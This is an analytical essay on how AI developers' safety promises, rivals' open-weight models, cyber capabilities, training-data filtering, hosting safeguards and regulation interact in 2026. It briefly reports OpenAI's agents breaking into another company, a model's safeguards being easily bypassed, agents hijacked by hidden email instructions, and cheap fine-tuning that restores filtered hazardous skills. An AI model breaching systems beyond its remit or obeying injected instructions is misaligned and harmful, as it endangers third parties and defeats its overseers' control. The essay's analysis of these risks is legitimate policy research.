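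The clause's narrow scope is a better protection. OpenAI could cite weak cyber safeguards at Z.ai to justify weakening its own cyber safeguards, but not its biological ones. The clause also doesn't allow OpenAI to skip tests or conceal results.

Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. If it thinks criminals already have a dangerous tool, it might accept a little more risk from OpenAI's version. OpenAI's special duty to announce a change applies only to the marginal-risk clause. The company also promises more generally to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it may shorten or redact them.

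Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew objections when OpenAI introduced it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticised the framework more broadly for not guaranteeing any particular measure, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. An advantage of the clause is that it requires OpenAI to admit when it relaxes its safeguards, whereas a company without such a clause might relax them for the same reason without telling anyone.

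OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause. It had a good opportunity in September 2026, when it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical cyber capability. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at about the same time. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days after *Path to Astra*, described new monitoring that takes significant computing power, and mentioned no adjustment for rivals.

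This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI didn't use the clause for Astra, because using it secretly would have broken the framework. It can't show how much weight the Safety Advisory Group gave to the baseline risk. The clause may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

### Anthropic's revision

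Anthropic changed its promises more fundamentally. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and it was supposed to pause if it couldn't. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and divided the policy into plans it expects to carry out by itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

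Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This applies the "someone worse" argument to a pause instead of a boycott. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It relaxed a firm promise because of what competitors might do, not because of a particular release.

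The policy now lets Anthropic use what it calls marginal risk analysis. If AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, the company may still justify going ahead, partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to risks that other systems would create anyway. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its own efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the overall risk.

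In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If one close competitor can't make that case, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not committed to do so.

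This policy doesn't single out open-weight developers either. The hacking ability of Z.ai's models would not by itself affect the appendix, which is about automating research. But a marginal risk analysis can include any other AI system, so Anthropic could cite an open-weight model in one. It would have good reason to, because the model's developer can't withdraw it.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
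|---|---|---|
| What rivals have to do | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Create risks that Anthropic can't prevent, or build a highly capable model without a strong safety case |
| Whether open-weight releases count | Yes, if they meet the other conditions | Yes, in a marginal risk analysis |
| What the developer may then do | Require weaker safeguards for that type of capability | Continue despite a high risk across the industry |
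| Main limits | Public announcement; no meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay better than the rival's | Published analysis; approval by the board and the trust if the argument is important |
| Known use | None announced | None announced, but similar reasoning led to the 2026 revision |

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether the old promise was worth keeping. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the promise. Karnofsky said that it created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that the company had given in. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to admit such constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep.

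Changing a promise openly is defensible, because customers can read the new version and decide whether they still want to buy. But they also lose a commitment they could have enforced. If Anthropic went ahead with a risky model after completing the required analysis and getting the approvals, it would not have broken the new promise, so customers could not call the decision a lapse. They would have to object to the policy itself, and it is harder to organise a protest against a policy than over a skipped test.

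Developers can also avoid a promise more simply, by interpreting it in their own favor. According to Gallagher, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework appeared to require, and argued that the wording was ambiguous. The framework of Elon Musk's company xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Neither explanation depended on a less safe rival, so a developer that can interpret its own rules this way may never need a special exception for competition.

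### The letter on open weights and Anthropic's reply

The argument became a public quarrel in July 2026. Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best US models at a fraction of the price, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The options included sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. Other reports suggested that officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

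Such a ban would weaken customers' power over closed developers. In the earlier illustration, a cheap open-weight model with safety 4 drew twenty customers away from a developer after a lapse. If a ban removed that model and there was no other alternative, all twenty would stay. A closed developer that persuaded the government to ban its cheapest competitors would therefore also protect itself from losing customers over future lapses.

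The technology industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

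The best evidence for this came from the previous month, when one government order cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. No order to Anthropic could have disabled a model that customers had downloaded to their own machines. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's related claim that defenders need capable models they can rely on during an attack.

However, a customer can also avoid depending on one supplier by using several closed developers. And if thousands of companies run the same open-weight model and someone finds a reliable way to hijack it, all of them are exposed, and the developer can't fix every copy. The letter's argument is a good one for having a variety of models, but it doesn't show that openness always makes AI safer.

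Many of the signatories would also profit from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Hosting providers such as Fireworks and Together AI depend directly on open models, and Uber uses them to control its costs. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which suits companies that want to build cheaper models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models but publish some open-weight ones. Neither would have wanted to seem hostile to the developers who buy their other products.

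Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post for the company on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed the rumoured ban because it would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments, who are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

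Amodei disagreed with the letter most strongly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, so security engineers' experience may be a poor guide to biological risks. Neither side proved its view of that balance, and Amodei said testing should settle the question.

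Amodei's point about legitimate businesses, which resembles Krikorian's, also weakens the "someone worse" defence. If Amodei is right, Anthropic can't say that an honest customer who leaves for a Chinese open-weight model makes cyberattacks by strangers more likely. It would have to point to some other harm, such as lost funding for its safety research.

### The accusation of protectionism

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. The company had a lot to protect, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its customers were paying premium prices for closed models while much cheaper open ones were catching up. Two of Amodei's three proposals would also hold back the Chinese companies that offer those cheaper models. Export controls would limit their computing power, and action against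 distillation would remove a shortcut that helps them keep up. Neither proposal would require Anthropic to change its own conduct.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's complaints about distillation. The company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, which made it awkward for Anthropic to object when others trained models on its models' outputs.

There is also evidence against a purely commercial motive. Amodei rejected a ban, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, and acknowledged that it would shield US companies from competition. He had set out the same concerns in an essay six months earlier, before Kimi K3 appeared. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's models too. The company had also shown that it would lose business over a principle when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February.

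Anthropic probably had both safety and commercial motives for supporting chip controls, which could slow the spread of dangerous models and also raise its profits. Those interests don't determine whether it was right. A customer should ask for stronger evidence when a company proposes a rule that helps it, and give the company more credit when it supports a rule that would cost it money. By that standard, Amodei's case for testing is stronger evidence of his sincerity than his case against distillation.

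### Brockman's warning

On 17 August, shortly after OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, OpenAI president Greg Brockman published *The Defender's Window*, a post about what organisations should learn from the breach. He argued that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in hacking. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, because Brockman's warning linked to its launch page.

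Brockman's best argument, which AISI had also made, was that defenders should use those few months to fix their own weaknesses. He described asking an OpenAI model to check his personal website, a simple one that he expected to have few weaknesses. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. If AI can repair ordinary systems that quickly, organisations that act early could end up safer than before.

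Measurements at the time partly supported the warning. AISI had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by only a few months on short cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a benchmark of exploits against well-protected software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The increase was alarming, but the best closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.3, as they had been of Kimi K3.

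Later events supported the warning but did not prove it right. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Many disclosures could mean that attackers have better tools, but also that defenders are finding flaws faster. It is also unclear from the number of disclosures how many of the flaws people found with open-weight models.

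OpenAI had products to sell to worried readers. A week before the post, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had announced new cyber-defence services for approved customers. Brockman recommended several OpenAI products by name, although he also told readers to consider competitors. OpenAI had signed the July letter in favour of open weights only weeks before. A company can consistently oppose a ban and warn about a particular model, but doing both allowed OpenAI to appear friendly to open developers while selling protection against their products.

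Brockman wrote that the breach showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do, and that the company was strengthening its safety requirements, so he did not use open-weight models as an excuse. Still, a reader could easily end up thinking more about Z.ai's next release than about OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents. Better defences were needed everywhere to prepare for that release, and OpenAI also needed to make changes to address its own failure, regardless of progress on either.

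### Does a worse rival excuse a lapse?

The "someone worse" argument concerns the consequences of punishing a developer for breaking a promise. To excuse the broken promise itself, the developer would have to show that keeping it would have helped the worse rival, which is implausible for most promises. A developer that skips a two-week biological test, for example, could have run it with only a short delay and kept its place in the market. The existence of a less safe model is also no evidence about whether the untested one is dangerous.

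A promise to stop development for a year is different, because a developer that keeps it could lose its competitive position. Even then, a developer that expects this problem can change the promise in advance and explain why, as Anthropic did. If a rival's conduct takes it by surprise, it can meet conditions like those in OpenAI's clause by checking that the rival is less safe, announcing what it is changing, and relaxing only the safeguards that the rival's conduct has made less useful. If it relaxes them quietly and mentions the rival only after someone finds out, critics have no way to check its reasons.

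The argument has more force when people are choosing a remedy. If most of a developer's customers would leave for a poorly protected open-weight model, its critics should look for a penalty that doesn't rely on customers making that move. They could ask customers to switch to a safer closed developer, to move only low-risk work, or to write penalties for skipped tests into their contracts. Employees can press for rules that bind every company. In July more than 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. A developer that says it can't be careful alone should welcome such rules, and critics can reasonably judge its sincerity by whether it does.

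Fines would also avoid pushing customers toward less safe models, because the developer loses money while its customers stay. But current fines are too small to replace the pressure of customers leaving. California's law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher reports that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a lapse would gain a developer $40 million and had a 50% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to be at least $80 million to deter it.

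## Could open-weight models become a safer place to go?

A careful customer has little reason to switch to a model that is easy to misuse and hijack. But open-weight developers, hosting providers and governments can all make open-weight models safer, and some of them began trying to do so in 2026.

The earlier illustration shows how much this could matter. In it, a lapse lowers a closed developer's safety from 10 to 6, and the developer's 100 potential customers differ in how strongly they prefer its model. Only the safety of the open-weight alternative varies in the table.

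| Safety of the alternative | Customers who leave because of the lapse | Change in safety for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 | −20 |
| 5 | 15 | −1 | −15 |
| 6 | 20 | None | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | +2 | +40 |

Raising the alternative's safety from 4 to 6 doubles the number of customers who leave and removes the harm of leaving. Raising it from 6 to 8 doesn't cause any more customers to leave, but it makes those who leave safer. A small improvement to a very poor alternative can increase the total loss. Going from 3 to 4 makes each departure less harmful but doubles the number of departures, so the loss grows from 15 to 20. That may still be worthwhile if the stronger threat of departures leads the developer to keep its promise.

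These figures cover only the kinds of safety that customers care about. Making an open-weight model harder to misuse won't make it more attractive to customers who don't care about crimes against strangers.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Trained refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, but a model that never learned a dangerous skill is harder to misuse because an attacker has to teach it the skill first.

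Moonshot tried a limited version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training done after a model first learns from huge amounts of text. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in an intermediate stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

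Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the security material. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Leaving out the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of how to build exploits by itself.

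Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But attackers can choose among open-weight models. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's cut does little for the public unless other developers make similar ones. The comparison is still useful because, as Maier suggests, people could ask other developers, open and closed, to publish the same figures.

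It is unclear how much further training would restore the missing skill in K3.1 Pro. Research on smaller models suggests that removal works better when done before initial training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered text related to dual-use biology out of the training data. The models still did poorly on tests of that knowledge after an attacker fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

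This kind of attack has become cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a high-end chip and cost around $50. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

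These prices are for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. Collecting one could be a serious obstacle for someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but it is much less of one in hacking, because descriptions of known software flaws are public. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a method for turning these descriptions into training exercises. The method raised an open-weight Qwen model's score on a test of finding flaws by 28.5 points, to 58.1%, well ahead of GLM-5.2 under the same one-hour limit. This shows that outsiders can add a good deal of hacking skill to a published model, although it was not an attempt to reverse data removal.

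Researchers are developing more durable methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They also adjusted the model every 50 steps during initial training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about twentyfold in this model but only threefold in the smallest, so the method might work better in larger ones. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's initial training. The leading open-weight models are also hundreds or thousands of times larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that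 far.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model so that sensitive knowledge is kept in separate modules, which a developer can delete. A developer could publish the weights without the cybersecurity module and offer the complete model only to approved security engineers. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the material, and the remaining model was similarly resistant to malicious fine-tuning. The research was a collaboration with Anthropic, which has not used the method in its products.

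Data removal mainly reduces strangers' misuse of open-weight models. Customers who worry about supporting a dangerous model could then make a stronger threat to leave a closed developer, but only slightly stronger if the open-weight model still solves 81% of exploit tasks. Data removal doesn't protect a departing customer from agent hijacking, and it makes the model less useful to security engineers who turned to open weights because closed models refused to help them.

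### Testing and waiting before release

OpenAI used both filtering and testing for gpt-oss in 2025. It wrote in the model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), that it had filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It tested the model using the worst-case fine-tuning described earlier.

This is a better test for an open-weight model than asking the published version harmful questions, because an attacker doesn't have to use the published version. But the result can go out of date if someone later finds a better training method or builds a better dataset.

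AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Moonshot made a similar argument for K3.1 Pro. A developer that releases open-weight models only when they are less capable than closed ones adds little to the most dangerous capabilities in existence, but this rule lets open-weight models become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. It also doesn't account for the safeguards that make closed models' most dangerous capabilities harder for criminals to reach.

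Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and published the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a German account of the release, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards easily, which is discouraging. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, so stronger refusals could never have stopped a determined attacker for long.

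A delay can do more good by giving defenders time to prepare. Axios reports that Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. If a project fixes a flaw before the weights are public, attackers who later download the model have one less weakness to exploit. But AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a two-week delay lengthened defenders' head start by only about a tenth. Many hospitals and small companies would need more than two weeks to install the updates.

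Z.ai was at least more open about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2. It had published nothing on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, but in GLM-5.3's documentation it acknowledges that these capabilities developed faster than expected and gives scores on several hacking tests. Customers who can compare such results can make a more credible threat to leave. The two-week waiting period slightly reduces misuse but has almost no effect on the threat, since a customer who is prepared to switch can wait that long.

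### Safeguards added by hosting providers and customers

Hosting providers can restore some of the protection that customers lose when they leave a closed developer. Mistral, a French AI developer, has released a small open-weight classifier called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. A provider could run a classifier like this on every request before the main model receives it, and again on every answer. A company with a homework app could add its own rule, such as one against writing whole essays.

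A criminal can self-host a model without the classifier, but an honest company deciding whether to leave a closed developer has no reason to. The classifier won't catch everything, particularly instructions hidden in a harmless-looking email, so the company should also limit what its AI agents can do without a person's approval.

Cost need not be an obstacle to filtering and monitoring. If they added 20% to the price of GLM-5.2, the model would still have cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in AISI's comparison of hacking tasks.

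Hosting providers have few obligations to add such protections. The large cloud companies forbid illegal use in their terms of service, but those terms don't detect it. One of the more specific requirements is in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, under which some companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This applies if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

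This requirement applies only to the largest cloud companies. Smaller hosting providers, which may have less money for monitoring, don't need a review. Neither does anyone who hosts GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under a standard permissive licence. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since it lets Z.ai bargain with large companies that would otherwise profit from its work without paying.

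Still, the clause shows how a developer could keep some influence after publishing the weights. Criminals will ignore a licence, but a well-known hosting provider that broke one would risk its reputation and assets. A developer could require every commercial host to run approved filters, keep logs and close abusive accounts. Any host that found these conditions too expensive could choose a model with a looser licence, so the requirement would work best if several leading developers adopted it.

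Better hosting helps departing customers more than any other measure that companies can take by themselves. It makes leaving more attractive to customers who want protection and less harmful for them and their users. But filters that are too strict would send security engineers back to self-hosting. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do some authorised security testing, because commercial services often refuse it. The firm prefers looser access for professionals who accept real accountability. Both hosting providers and closed developers could offer this.

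### Rules for open and closed developers alike

Voluntary measures leave the most careful open-weight developer competing with less careful ones. A legal minimum, such as mandatory testing, could prevent this. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological attacks.

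Some supporters of open models would accept part of this. The commentary in AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks, but says governments could require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

The same test could still affect the two kinds of developer very differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a stronger classifier and try again. An open-weight developer can't count on a protection that users can switch off, so it would have to remove the dangerous capability or withhold the weights. Customers would then have safer alternatives, but possibly fewer of them.

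Existing rules differ in how they treat open weights:

- **European Union.** The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. A voluntary code for complying with the Act recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it, the code emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to the people who will use it.
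- **California.** SB 53, as passed in 2025, has no general exemption for open weights. Its duties depend on how much computing power a developer used for training, and the heaviest ones apply only to developers with large revenues.
- **US federal government.** The White House relies on the voluntary framework mentioned earlier, which reportedly left out open-weight models. Forkast traces it to Executive Order 14409.
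- **China.** The 2023 rules on generative AI cover both kinds of model, but Özcan and colleagues found that they concentrate on matters such as content control and intellectual property.

The gap in China's rules matters because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. European law can apply to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and California could try to fine them, but neither Europe nor California can recall files that people have already downloaded.

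Common rules might also entrench the large closed developers. Critics accuse Anthropic of proposing requirements that only rich companies could afford, which would eliminate cheap competitors in the name of safety. If that happened, customers would have fewer places to go after a lapse, and the developers they were trying to discipline would be the most likely to benefit.

The usual reply is that a capability threshold would exempt small developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but says AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The reply is incomplete because the threshold would not exempt the most capable open-weight models, which are the ones a closed developer's customers would switch to. But the developers of those models are not small, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a $5 million test would add only a percent or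 two to that cost.

Liability is a bigger threat to open-weight developers than the cost of testing. AI Frontiers notes that a closed developer can control how people use its model, while an open-weight developer may be held responsible for what others do with modified copies. A rule that required tests but didn't make developers liable for every later misuse would address much of this concern. Independent institutes could also run the tests, so that no developer had to pay a competitor or rely on its standards.

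If well-designed rules applied to all capable models, customers could expect a minimum level of safety from any of them. Leaving a developer would then do less harm, and the threat to leave would be stronger. Customers would also have less need to threaten to leave, since a developer that skipped a legally required test would face a regulator. But if the rules kept most capable open-weight models off the market, they would weaken customers' bargaining power while reducing misuse.

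### If the best open-weight developers stop publishing

Open-weight models could also become a worse alternative if developers stop releasing the weights of their best models. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Alibaba said the model rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The company had been one of the most important open-weight developers. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of its Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers.

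Other companies had moved in the same direction. *Open weights are quietly closing up* notes that Meta did not publish the weights of its Muse Spark models, and that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required very large commercial users to display the model's name. One reason is that training is expensive, and a developer that gives away its weights earns nothing when another company hosts them. Safety can also be a reason, or at least a convenient explanation. Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might withhold its most capable models.

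The trend isn't uniform. DeepSeek made its licence more permissive, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only days before Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's. Few developers can afford to train a leading model, so two or three companies could quickly change the situation in either direction.

If more developers stopped publishing their models' weights, the threat to leave for an open-weight model would weaken. In the illustration, ten customers leave for an alternative with safety 4. If that alternative fell behind by one unit of value, only five would leave, and if it fell behind by two, nobody would. *Open weights are quietly closing up* warns that closed developers might also raise their prices. They would then lose more revenue for each customer who left, but that wouldn't deter them if customers had nowhere to go.

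Customers could still switch to Qwen4-Max, which is now another closed competitor. That might be safer than self-hosting an unfiltered open-weight model, because Alibaba can monitor Qwen4-Max's users and correct the model. But a US company that ran Qwen on an American hosting service to keep its data in the country can't do the same with Qwen4-Max unless Alibaba permits it, so Qwen4-Max may not be an option for that company.

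Copies that companies have already downloaded would keep working. An ageing model may be good enough for years at a job like summarising phone calls. It would be a worse choice for an agent that reads emails from strangers, because attackers would keep inventing new ways to hijack such agents and the model's developer might no longer publish improved versions.
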